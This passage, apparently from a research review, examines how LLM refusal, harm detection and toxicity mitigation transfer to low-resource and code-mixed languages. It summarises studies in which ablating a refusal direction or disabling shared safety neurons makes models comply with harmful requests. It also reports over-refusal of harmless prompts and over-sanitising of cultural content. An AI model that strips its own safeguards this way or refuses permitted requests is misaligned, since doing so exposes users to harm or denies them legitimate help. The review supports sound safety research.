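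| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Calibrated classifier | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

The classifier scored 54.5, about 20 points above the untouched models' 34.0, which is a large gain for 64 examples per language. The untouched models are a more useful baseline than CAST, the better of the two rival methods, because CAST scored 33.6 and did no better than leaving the models alone.

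Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 with a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, but adding the local examples raised it to 41.5. Qwen and Gemma gained most of their improvement without those examples.

The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had labelled 94% harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts harmful, but the model didn't refuse them even with a stronger signal. The most extreme case was Amharic, where the classifier recognised 84% of the harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32%.

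This complicates Ifebi and colleagues' conclusion from their probes that models refuse whenever the harm signal is strong enough. Qwen may be unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic. The judge would count this as a failure to refuse, and a better threshold wouldn't fix it.

Translated prompts don't explain the whole result. Aziz and colleagues also tested the models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, which native speakers wrote or edited. Depending on the model, they refused 6% to 16% of these prompts without the classifier's guidance and 60% to 89% with it. This test of the models' answers included only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless local requests the models would also have refused.

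### Does one direction control refusal in every language?

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from research on English. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one direction to a chat model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 14 languages and found that removing a direction learned from English, German, Chinese or Thai makes models answer most harmful requests in the other languages too.

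Conversely, adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which would explain why a direction from one language could work in another.

Wang and colleagues calculate their "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless prompts, much as Aziz and colleagues calculate their "harmfulness direction", so the different names can be confusing. But Wang and colleagues use activations at the markers after the user's text, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the decision to refuse. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore mainly about how models refuse, and they acknowledge that recognising harm is an earlier step.

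The term "safety-aligned" also matters because it limits the claim to languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Yoruba wasn't one of them. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals can fail outside English, even if languages share a refusal direction, because the model separates harmful and harmless prompts poorly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and 0 when they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, even though its clusters were more distinct in Yoruba. Poor separation can't explain the higher compliance in Yoruba, but a downward shift in the prompts' scores along the refusal direction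 could.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so Anastasiia Ivanova repeated the tests in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, she reports that adding the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B reduced its compliance with harmful prompts from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, where the model already refused fairly often.

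Transfer the other way was much weaker. It is hard to measure because a model that already answers 92% of harmful Tajik prompts has few refusals left to remove, so compliance can be high even if a direction does nothing. Ivanova therefore calculated each direction's effect as a share of those refusals. The English and Belarusian directions had large effects in almost every language, but the Tajik and Bashkir directions didn't weaken refusals even in their own languages.

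She concludes that directions from badly aligned languages don't reliably control refusal in any language. Her figures suggest a milder conclusion, because the Tajik direction had about 63% of its maximum possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English. The evidence also comes from only one model, and nobody with native proficiency checked the translations.

This asymmetry fits the findings of Aziz and colleagues. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless prompts barely formed separate clusters, so the difference between their averages is small and gives a poor estimate of the relevant direction. Aziz and colleagues also found that when only a few examples were available, recalibrating the high-resource direction usually worked better than calculating a new one from the low-resource language.

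There is similar evidence from individual neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of neurons that contribute to refusals both in English and in another language. Disabling these shared neurons in two models raised the attack success rate (ASR) outside English by 6 to 12 percentage points. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it by at most 1.4 points.

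The researchers argue that other languages rely strictly on the English mechanism. But disabling all the safety neurons they found for each language raised the average attack success rate by 26 to 37 points. The comparison is rough because that average also includes English, but it is consistent with a substantial contribution from neurons that aren't shared.

A single refusal direction is probably a simplification even in English. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The studies of transfer may therefore be measuring what the kinds of refusal have in common and missing some of the differences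 between them.

### African languages that retain little of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much bleaker conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set, then rewrote each question to suit local culture and ways of speaking.

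The researchers calculated the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in English ($r_{en}$) and in each African language ($r_\ell$). They then measured how much of the English difference appeared in the other language:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}} \times 100$$

In the invented example, the English difference was (3, 4). If the Hausa difference were (2, −1), the retained share would be (6 − 4)/25, or 8%. The harmful and harmless Hausa prompts would still differ, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the English one.

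This table gives the retained shares for the direct translations, as percentages:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Every figure except Llama's for Swahili is below 10%. The rewritten prompts gave similar results. Native speakers who read Llama's answers also found its refusal behaviour somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

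A low retained share can coexist with a high AUC. The share depends on how far the average harmful prompt scores above the average harmless one, while the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the Hausa example, that gap would be just 0.4, compared with 5 in English, but it would still be enough for an AUC of 1 if scores within each group barely varied. One would also expect a small gap if harmful prompts score too low to trigger refusals.

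The negative shares are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. They mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for Swahili and Amharic in both Llama and Qwen. One possible reason is that they calculated their direction from ten languages combined, which may have cancelled out features peculiar to English. They also chose the layer in each model where the direction most influenced refusals, whereas Oppong and colleagues report their main results for the same layer in every model. The two studies also used different prompts.

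Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. They base this partly on how similar the models' activations are for the direct and rewritten prompts. However, they subtracted the same average activation for harmless prompts from both, which would make the two look alike even if the model had detected only a topic or a style of question. A fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request is more direct evidence of understanding, but it is one example. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

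### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with everyday instructions, which a model might tell apart by wording alone. It is harder to recognise that a question about killing a frozen computer program is harmless. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether the harm signal is still present in this harder case. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. One test used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, and the other used XSTest, a set in which harmful and harmless requests have similar wording.

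| Language | AUC, everyday instructions (Qwen2.5-7B) | AUC, similar wording (Qwen2.5-7B) | AUC, similar wording (Aya-Expanse-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The signal seems almost intact in every language with everyday instructions, but with similar wording it weakens considerably in Telugu and Swahili and nearly disappears in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, as the first explanation predicts. If they are right, the calibrated classifier may also cause more needless refusals than the 12.7% Aziz and colleagues measured, because the harmless prompts in that test were easy to recognise.

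Balani and Panda describe the XSTest prompts they label "harmful" as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, which would leave no harmful prompts in their second test. This flaw concerns the paper's central comparison, but it is probably a mistake in the description, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the same numbers they used.

Mistranslation is another concern, because one wrong word can make a harmless request of this kind harmful. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in Telugu, though a check of overall similarity can miss one wrong word.

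The way models split words into fragments may also matter. Qwen used about eight fragments in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both fragmentation and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer reliably predicted the drop. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate the two effects. Fragmentation alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because Qwen split Hindi as finely as Amharic but lost far less of the signal in Hindi.

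### Which tests show cause and effect?

AUCs, retained shares and silhouette scores describe a model's activations without changing them, so they can show that weak signals and missing refusals occur together, but not that one causes the other. Wang, Ivanova and Aziz tested for causation by changing the activations or disabling neurons and observing how the answers changed. Their main results are compatible. A direction learned from well-resourced languages can produce refusals in languages where the model seldom refuses, although it has less effect in some of them.

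That supports the second explanation only if the model still answers harmless requests, since a strong enough push towards refusal can make a model refuse almost anything. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) illustrates the problem. Faruna strengthened the English direction in four models whenever the signal was below a set level. In Llama-3.1-70B, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa.

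Those gains would be strong evidence if the 70B model still answered harmless prompts, but Faruna didn't measure whether it did. He argues that the intervention changed the model's outputs very little, but his measure of that change exceeded his own limit in both Yoruba and Igala. In the smaller Llama-3-8B, the same method made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are easier to interpret because Faruna measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. In Igala, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 49 points while the model refused only 6% of harmless ones, so it was responding to something about the harm. In Hausa, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 51 points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. Even the Igala result may overstate the gain in safety, because when Faruna read a sample of answers, most of the apparent refusals from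 the smaller models were statements that they were unsure of the language.

Arabic doesn't fit the pattern. In Faruna's tests, strengthening the English direction reduced refusals in Arabic by 20 points in the 70B model and 10 points in Qwen. Wang and colleagues, who also tested Arabic, found that it increased refusals across languages. Faruna attributes his result to a mismatch between Arabic and English activations. But by his measure, Llama-3-8B's activations for harmful prompts in Arabic and Yoruba were about equally far from those in English, yet the model refused 90% of the Arabic prompts and 14% of the Yoruba ones. Evidently, a model's activations for a language can differ greatly from those for English and the model can still refuse harmful prompts in that language.

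## Do models produce more toxic or locally offensive text in these languages?

Safety training is meant to reduce toxic text as well as teach refusal. In 2024, models wrote slightly more toxic text in languages with less training data. Safety training in English alone greatly reduced toxicity in many other languages. But the standard tests cover fewer than 20 languages, almost all with plenty of text online, and they miss much of what offends people locally.

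### How researchers score toxicity

Researchers usually measure toxicity by giving a model the beginning of a text and having a classifier score its continuation from 0 to 1. Most use Perspective API, Google's tool for moderating online comments, which detects remarks rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

Because a model writes something different each time, researchers collect several continuations of each prompt. They may report the average score or the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If each continuation has an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the probability for 25 continuations is

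$$1-(1-0.02)^{25} \approx 0.40$$

With ten continuations it would be only 18%. A model that is seldom toxic can therefore have a high toxicity probability, and figures from two studies are comparable only if both collected the same number of continuations.

Perspective supports 18 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Scores aren't comparable even between supported languages. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) found that scores differed significantly across languages for simple toxic sentences that are easy to translate. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open multilingual model, reports that harmless English prompts scored as more toxic after translation into certain languages. Poor translation could explain some of the increase, but Perspective's scores for the original English prompts had also changed between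 2020 and 2023.

Pozzobon and colleagues therefore also measure the percentage by which each model's score falls after training. This helps, but it doesn't remove every error. Suppose training halves a model's true score from 0.20 to 0.10 in two languages, but the classifier adds 0.10 to every score in one of them. The measured score in that language falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a reduction of 33% instead of the true 50%.

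### A small gap in 2024

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly from web pages, and tested 62 models on a sample of them. It concluded that models' output is more toxic in languages with fewer resources. The table gives average toxicity scores for three of the multilingual models.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
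|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ (7.1 billion parameters) | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

All three models scored highest in the low-resource group, but the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only about 10%. Its toxicity probability was 26% in the high-resource group and 27% in the low-resource group.

Jain and colleagues also use "low-resource" loosely, for the least-resourced of their 17 languages. They sort languages by an existing scheme of six classes. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) lists the classes for the same languages, and by that list the low-resource group seems to contain only Indonesian, which counts as high-resource by its share of Common Crawl. Jain and colleagues also found so little toxic Indonesian text that they added machine-translated prompts. Their result is a reasonable baseline for large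 languages, but it provides almost no evidence about Yoruba or Somali.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found a wider gap among European languages. Given toxic prompts, Llama-8B as Meta released it produced harmful text for 2.8% of prompts in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and for 8.8% in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Guard models scored the responses, and GPT-4o mini settled their disagreements, so the gap doesn't depend on Perspective. It could still reflect the guard models' weaknesses in the smaller languages.

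### Training on English alone

The best evidence that toxicity training transfers comes from Li, Yong and Bach's *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, to train six models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not. They then tested the models in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations for each prompt. The table gives the average toxicity probability.

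| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of their parameters but retrained the two smaller models in full. All six models became somewhat less fluent, and the larger ones also wrote less varied text. mGPT became only modestly less fluent, which is unlikely to explain a twelvefold fall in toxicity.

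To find out why the training transferred, the researchers examined mGPT's neurons. In simplified form, a layer of neurons adds the following to the model's activations:

$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_j \sigma(k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

Here x is the text so far, and kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to. The function σ stays near zero unless x matches that pattern. When x matches, the neuron adds vⱼ, which makes certain words more likely to come next.

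Li and colleagues found 36 neurons, out of mGPT's 196,608, that were active on toxic English prompts and whose vⱼ makes toxic words more likely. Several of them made words for the same idea more likely in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, German and Russian. Turning down all 36 reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, which is good evidence that these neurons help cause toxic text. English training also made them less active in every language.

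Transfer was strongest for languages that mGPT represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which checks whether the English sentence whose representation is closest to that of a sentence in another language is its translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in each language's worst toxicity scores. Spanish, Italian and Dutch were among the languages where toxicity fell most. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT had seen less text in those four than in the other 13.

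However, a weak classifier could produce part of this pattern. If Perspective scores harmless Hindi text too high, the percentage fall in toxicity will look too small in Hindi, as in the example above. The 17 languages also included no truly low-resource ones, because Perspective doesn't support any. If the correlation holds beyond the tested languages, transfer should be weaker to Yoruba than to Hindi.

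### Why might toxicity transfer when refusal doesn't?

One explanation is that English training can act directly on a model's choice of words. If one neuron promotes slurs in many languages, turning it down in English turns it down in the others too. Refusal, by contrast, depends on recognising a harmful request, and Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages often score too low to trigger a refusal.

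The choice of languages may also explain the contrast. Refusal failed most clearly in languages such as Yoruba, Tajik and Amharic, which Li and colleagues couldn't test. A fairer comparison would measure both behaviours in the same languages, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did. They started with a version of Llama-8B whose refusals other developers had removed, then trained it to refuse, using either 2,889 English examples or 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

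| Training of Llama-8B | Harmful requests (%) | Toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 18.1 |
| English only | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Both behaviours transferred, and English-only training did slightly better than training in all 12 languages. But when the model trained only in English received harmful requests in the six smaller languages, it replied in the same language only 47% of the time, so many of its apparent successes may be refusals in English.

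The 70-billion-parameter version answered in the user's language, and English-only training worked less well on it. After that training, 9.1% of its answers in the six smaller languages were harmful, compared with 0.8% after training in all 12. In Slovenian, 19.8% were harmful after English-only training. Krasnodębska and colleagues report toxicity results only for the smaller model, so we can't tell from their study whether toxicity training would have transferred better than refusal training in the larger one.

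Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, seem to contradict the 2024 result. They trained Aya Expanse, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured its toxicity in seven. Spanish training lowered the average score by 10.4 points, from a starting point of 23.1, but English training raised it by 2.0. (Their text credits English with a reduction of 2.3 points, which is the figure their table gives for Arabic.)

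English training made the model more toxic in English as well, by 1.4 points, so there was no improvement that could have failed to transfer. Training on neutral sentences also differs from preference tuning because it never shows the model what to avoid. One column of the results appears to be for Amharic, which would be the only low-resource language in any of these toxicity tests, but Perspective doesn't support Amharic.

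### Offence without offensive words

People can find a text deeply offensive even if it contains no insult or slur. De Wynter and colleagues give the example of Thailand, where a plain question about a monarch's role could lead to an answer that offends readers or even breaks the law. A classifier trained on rude comments would probably rate such an answer as harmless.

Their test set, RTP-LX, includes both kinds of prompt. For each of 28 languages, professional translators adapted about 1,000 English prompts from Reddit, replacing American references where they could. For every language except English, the researchers also collected 50 to 100 prompts that were tied to the local culture, hard to translate into English, and free of openly toxic words. Overall, 24% of the prompts contained a word from a list of known toxic words, but the share was about eight percentage points lower for the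 local prompts than for the translated ones. The ban on openly toxic words explains at least part of that difference.

De Wynter and colleagues also asked several language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, to label the prompts. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well but were poor at recognising subtle offence. Their labels often differed from people's on bias and microaggressions, which are remarks that demean a group indirectly. They also matched people's labels less in languages with fewer resources. A study that relies on a model to score toxicity is therefore likely to miss much of the harm that local prompts could reveal.

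Models can also be too cautious about causing offence. *AlignCultura* (2026) counts several cultural failures separately, including stereotyping, treating a diverse culture as uniform, and over-sanitising, which means refusing or hedging until the cultural content disappears. Over-sanitising was common in open models, and over-sanitised responses would do well on a toxicity measure.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, tested nine small open models on prejudiced questions about 11 cultures. The 74 "global" questions were the same for every culture, apart from an opening phrase that named it. The 348 "local" questions concerned tensions within a particular culture. Seven of the nine models gave harmful answers more often to the local questions. These are averages over the nine models:

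| Questions | Harmful answers, single question (%) | Harmful answers, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 27.3 | 42.7 |
| Local | 60.4 | 24.8 |

Local questions were much riskier than global ones when asked on their own, but less risky in a conversation of five to eight turns. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the earlier turns made the local questions seem more ordinary, so the judges were less likely to label the answers harmful. If so, the reversal reflects how the answers were judged as much as how the models behaved.

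The global average of 27.3% is inconsistent with how the researchers say they chose their questions. They say they kept only questions that drew harmful answers from most of the models, which should put the average above 50%.

The study is also about cultures more than languages. Its questions must have been in English, because its results for Phi, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, excluding the questions about American culture, match the English baseline in the later code-mixing study from the same university. The results show that a model can mishandle questions about Bengali culture, but not whether it does so more often when asked in Bengali.

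Banerjee and colleagues also built a training set to reduce these harms, with 1,138 global questions, 17,439 local ones and about 6,700 safe examples. They report that models supplied both the answers and the preferences, although they also credit the data to feedback from diverse annotators. Llama models wrote safe answers, Mistral wrote harmful ones, and GPT-4 chose the better answer when both were safe.

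The results depended heavily on the training method. With ORPO, which adds a penalty for the rejected answer, Mistral's harmful answers fell from 72.0% to 2.4% on local questions and from 17.7% to 3.1% on global ones. The paper's headline claim of a fall from 71.96% to 3.07% combines the local starting point with the global result. With DPO, the method Li and colleagues used, Phi's harmful answers on local questions rose from 35.6% to 56.4%. The low rates with ORPO don't prove that a model has learned about a culture, since refusing every question that mentions the culture would also produce a low rate.

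Local prompts cover subjects that translated ones leave out. Models also often give more harmful answers to local prompts, as Akinode and colleagues found when they adapted standard prompts to African settings. Some of that increase may be because the local prompts are harder.

### The same prompt in 12 South Asian languages

In *IndicSafe*, the researchers wrote local prompts once and translated them, which makes languages easier to compare. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, describe 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and politics, 125 of them harmless. A team with regional expertise wrote them in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. GPT-4o labelled the answers of ten models as safe, unsafe, refusals or ambiguous. Overall, 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. Results for six of the models show how widely they differed:

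| Model | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Consistency across languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 4 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7 | 16.1 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.5 | 16.0 | 63.8 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. They don't reconcile this with the much higher figures in the table, which range from 58% to 85%. The figures could be compatible if the higher ones measure something less strict, such as how often the answer in a given language gets the prompt's most common label. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of getting that label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

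The labels also exaggerate the inconsistency. An appropriate refusal counts as safe, but refusal is also a separate label. GPT-4o could therefore label the same refusal "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Odia, and the prompt would count as inconsistent. The "unsafe" label includes factual errors, so some of Qwen's 49.5% may be mistakes rather than offensive or dangerous text.

Ambiguous answers were most common in Odia, where they made up 53.8% of Qwen's responses. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggest uncertainty and a lack of regional training data as causes, but the length limit may also have contributed. Answers were limited to 200 tokens, which is about 25 words at the rate Balani and Panda measured for a later Qwen model in Telugu. In one published Kannada example, GPT-4o labelled an answer ambiguous because it was incomplete.

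Over-refusal is easier to interpret because the prompts were harmless. Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali. Qwen refused 33.6% in Hindi, so the problem isn't confined to the languages with the least text. Llama 4, a much stronger model, still refused 23.2% in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini had the lowest rates. These figures cover only South Asian languages, so they don't show how much more often the models refuse in those languages than in English.

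### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about what is offensive, and researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here, pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 45% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

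Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.62 for RTP-LX and 0.67 for *IndicSafe*. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people who checked its *IndicSafe* labels was 0.64. It was higher on harmful instructions (0.71) than on caste and gender discrimination or political manipulation (both 0.61), so GPT-4o was a less reliable judge on some of the subjects that local tests are meant to cover.

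Each study reduced the disagreements to a single label. De Wynter and colleagues took the majority view of three annotators, or the average if there was no majority. They also gave everyone a common set of values to consult when in doubt. For *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer made the final decision. Banerjee and colleagues used seven students from each culture to check the questions, but four people with experience in AI safety settled disputes over the answers. Those four had a kappa of 0.94, so they applied a similar standard, but people in the 11 cultures may not share it.

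A majority vote can also hide who is offended. Suppose three people label a remark about caste, and only the one from the caste it concerns finds it demeaning. The final label is "harmless", the same as if nobody had objected. Publishing each person's label, with some information about their background, would let other researchers see these disagreements.

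## Are answers less accurate in these languages, and do corrections carry over?

Suppose someone asks a model in Kannada who the UK's prime minister is, and the model gives the wrong name. It may never have learned the right one, or it may give the right name in English but not in Kannada. It may also be unsure and, instead of admitting doubt, invent a name or accept a wrong one that the user suggested.

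If a model can state a fact or admit doubt in English but not in Kannada, something it learned hasn't carried over. If it never learned the fact in any language, there was nothing to transfer. An ordinary accuracy score counts all these cases as wrong answers, so researchers need special tests to tell them apart.

### Facts a model can recall in only some languages

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Each model was asked every question ten times in each language, without web search. If a model correctly answers a question about a German article when asked in German but not in Hindi, it has the fact but can't retrieve it in Hindi.

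An obvious measure is the share of facts recalled in the original language that the model also recalls in the others. But a model that answered every question correctly half the time, in every language, would score only 50% despite having no language gap. Bajpai and colleagues therefore compare success rates question by question:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here sᵢ is the share of correct attempts at question i in the original language, and tᵢ is the average share in the other languages. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 10 of 10 attempts in the original language and an average of 8 of 10 in the others. On a second question, it is correct in 5 of 10 attempts in the original language and an average of 4 of 10 in the others. Its score is (0.8 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

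| Model | Correct in other languages (%) | Drop from original language (points) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 8.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.4 | 2.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 48.2 |

Gemma has the smallest drop only because it gets so few of the facts right in any language. Missing knowledge also explains most of the stronger models' errors. Opus, for example, was wrong 55% of the time in the other languages, compared with 45% in the original one.

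Transfer averaged 61.7% between languages with different scripts, compared with 79.1% between languages that share one. The 12 languages include Hindi and Hebrew but none as low-resource as Yoruba or Somali, so these results probably understate the problem for low-resource languages.

Some of the facts are in the model but hard to retrieve. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering, its transfer score rose from 60.4% to 81.7%. It reasoned almost entirely in English, but English isn't always the best language to reason in. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a model reached a wrong answer when reasoning in English and the right one when reasoning in Japanese.

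*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested transfer more directly by removing Persian text about the subjects of its questions from a model's training data, so the model could learn those facts only from English. The model's score for transfer into Persian, calculated in the simpler way, was 39.9%, compared with 26.0% for a model without the knowledge. If the 26.0% reflects lucky guesses, only about 19% of the facts transferred.

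### Right answers in the wrong language

A model can also answer correctly but in a language the user didn't choose. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, counted such answers separately from wrong facts. They gave 14 open models 10,265 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, and told them to answer in the language of the question. These instructions were written either in that language or in English. The table gives results for five models, with scores from 0 to 1.

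| Model | Wrong language, English instructions (%) | Wrong language, matching instructions (%) | Score, English instructions | Score, matching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9 | 28.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1 | 21.9 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.0 | 18.3 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 36.1 | 41.8 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.5 | 16.2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

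When the instructions were in the same language as the question, 11 of the 14 models answered in the wrong language less often. But accuracy fell in 13 models and rose in none.

The average score across all models and tasks was 0.23. It rose to 0.385 when Terdalkar and colleagues checked each answer given in the wrong language against the correct answer in that language and also accepted small spelling differences. The higher figure combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from language alone, but most of the errors remain unexplained by either. The questions include maths and word-ordering puzzles as well as facts, so 0.385 isn't a measure of factual accuracy.

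*PolyFact* (2026) found that models were prone to giving the right answer in English instead of the user's language when that language also uses the Latin script. A bilingual user may hardly notice, but the answer may be useless to someone who doesn't read English.

### Questions that mix languages

For mixed-language questions, the best evidence comes from CodeMixQA, a test that Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* They started with 1,000 hard factual questions in English and had GPT-5.2 mix each with another language. The test has 16 versions covering 12 language pairs, because the Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu questions come in both their usual scripts and Latin letters.

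Accuracy fell by an average of about 11% in relative terms across 11 models. Scores were already low, so the average loss was only two or three points out of 100. GPT-4.1 went from 40.1 in English to 36.8, and gpt-oss-120b from 28.3 to 22.2. The models could retrieve the missed facts in English, so this is a failure of transfer, though mild compared with the changes in refusal that some code-mixing studies report.

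Scores varied with the language mixed with English. GPT-4.1 scored 38.5 when the questions mixed English with Indonesian and 33.6 when they mixed it with Toba Batak, a regional language of Indonesia. Romanisation had no consistent effect. It made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's score in Hindi, but gpt-oss-120b's score in Marathi fell from 23.1 to 18.4.

Winata and colleagues compared mixed questions only with English ones. The test had no version entirely in Hindi, so it can't show whether adding English words helps a Hindi speaker get a correct answer. The models also did slightly better on the questions that native speakers rated least natural, those that kept English grammar. A test built from such questions would therefore understate the drop in accuracy for real users.

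### Inventing an answer

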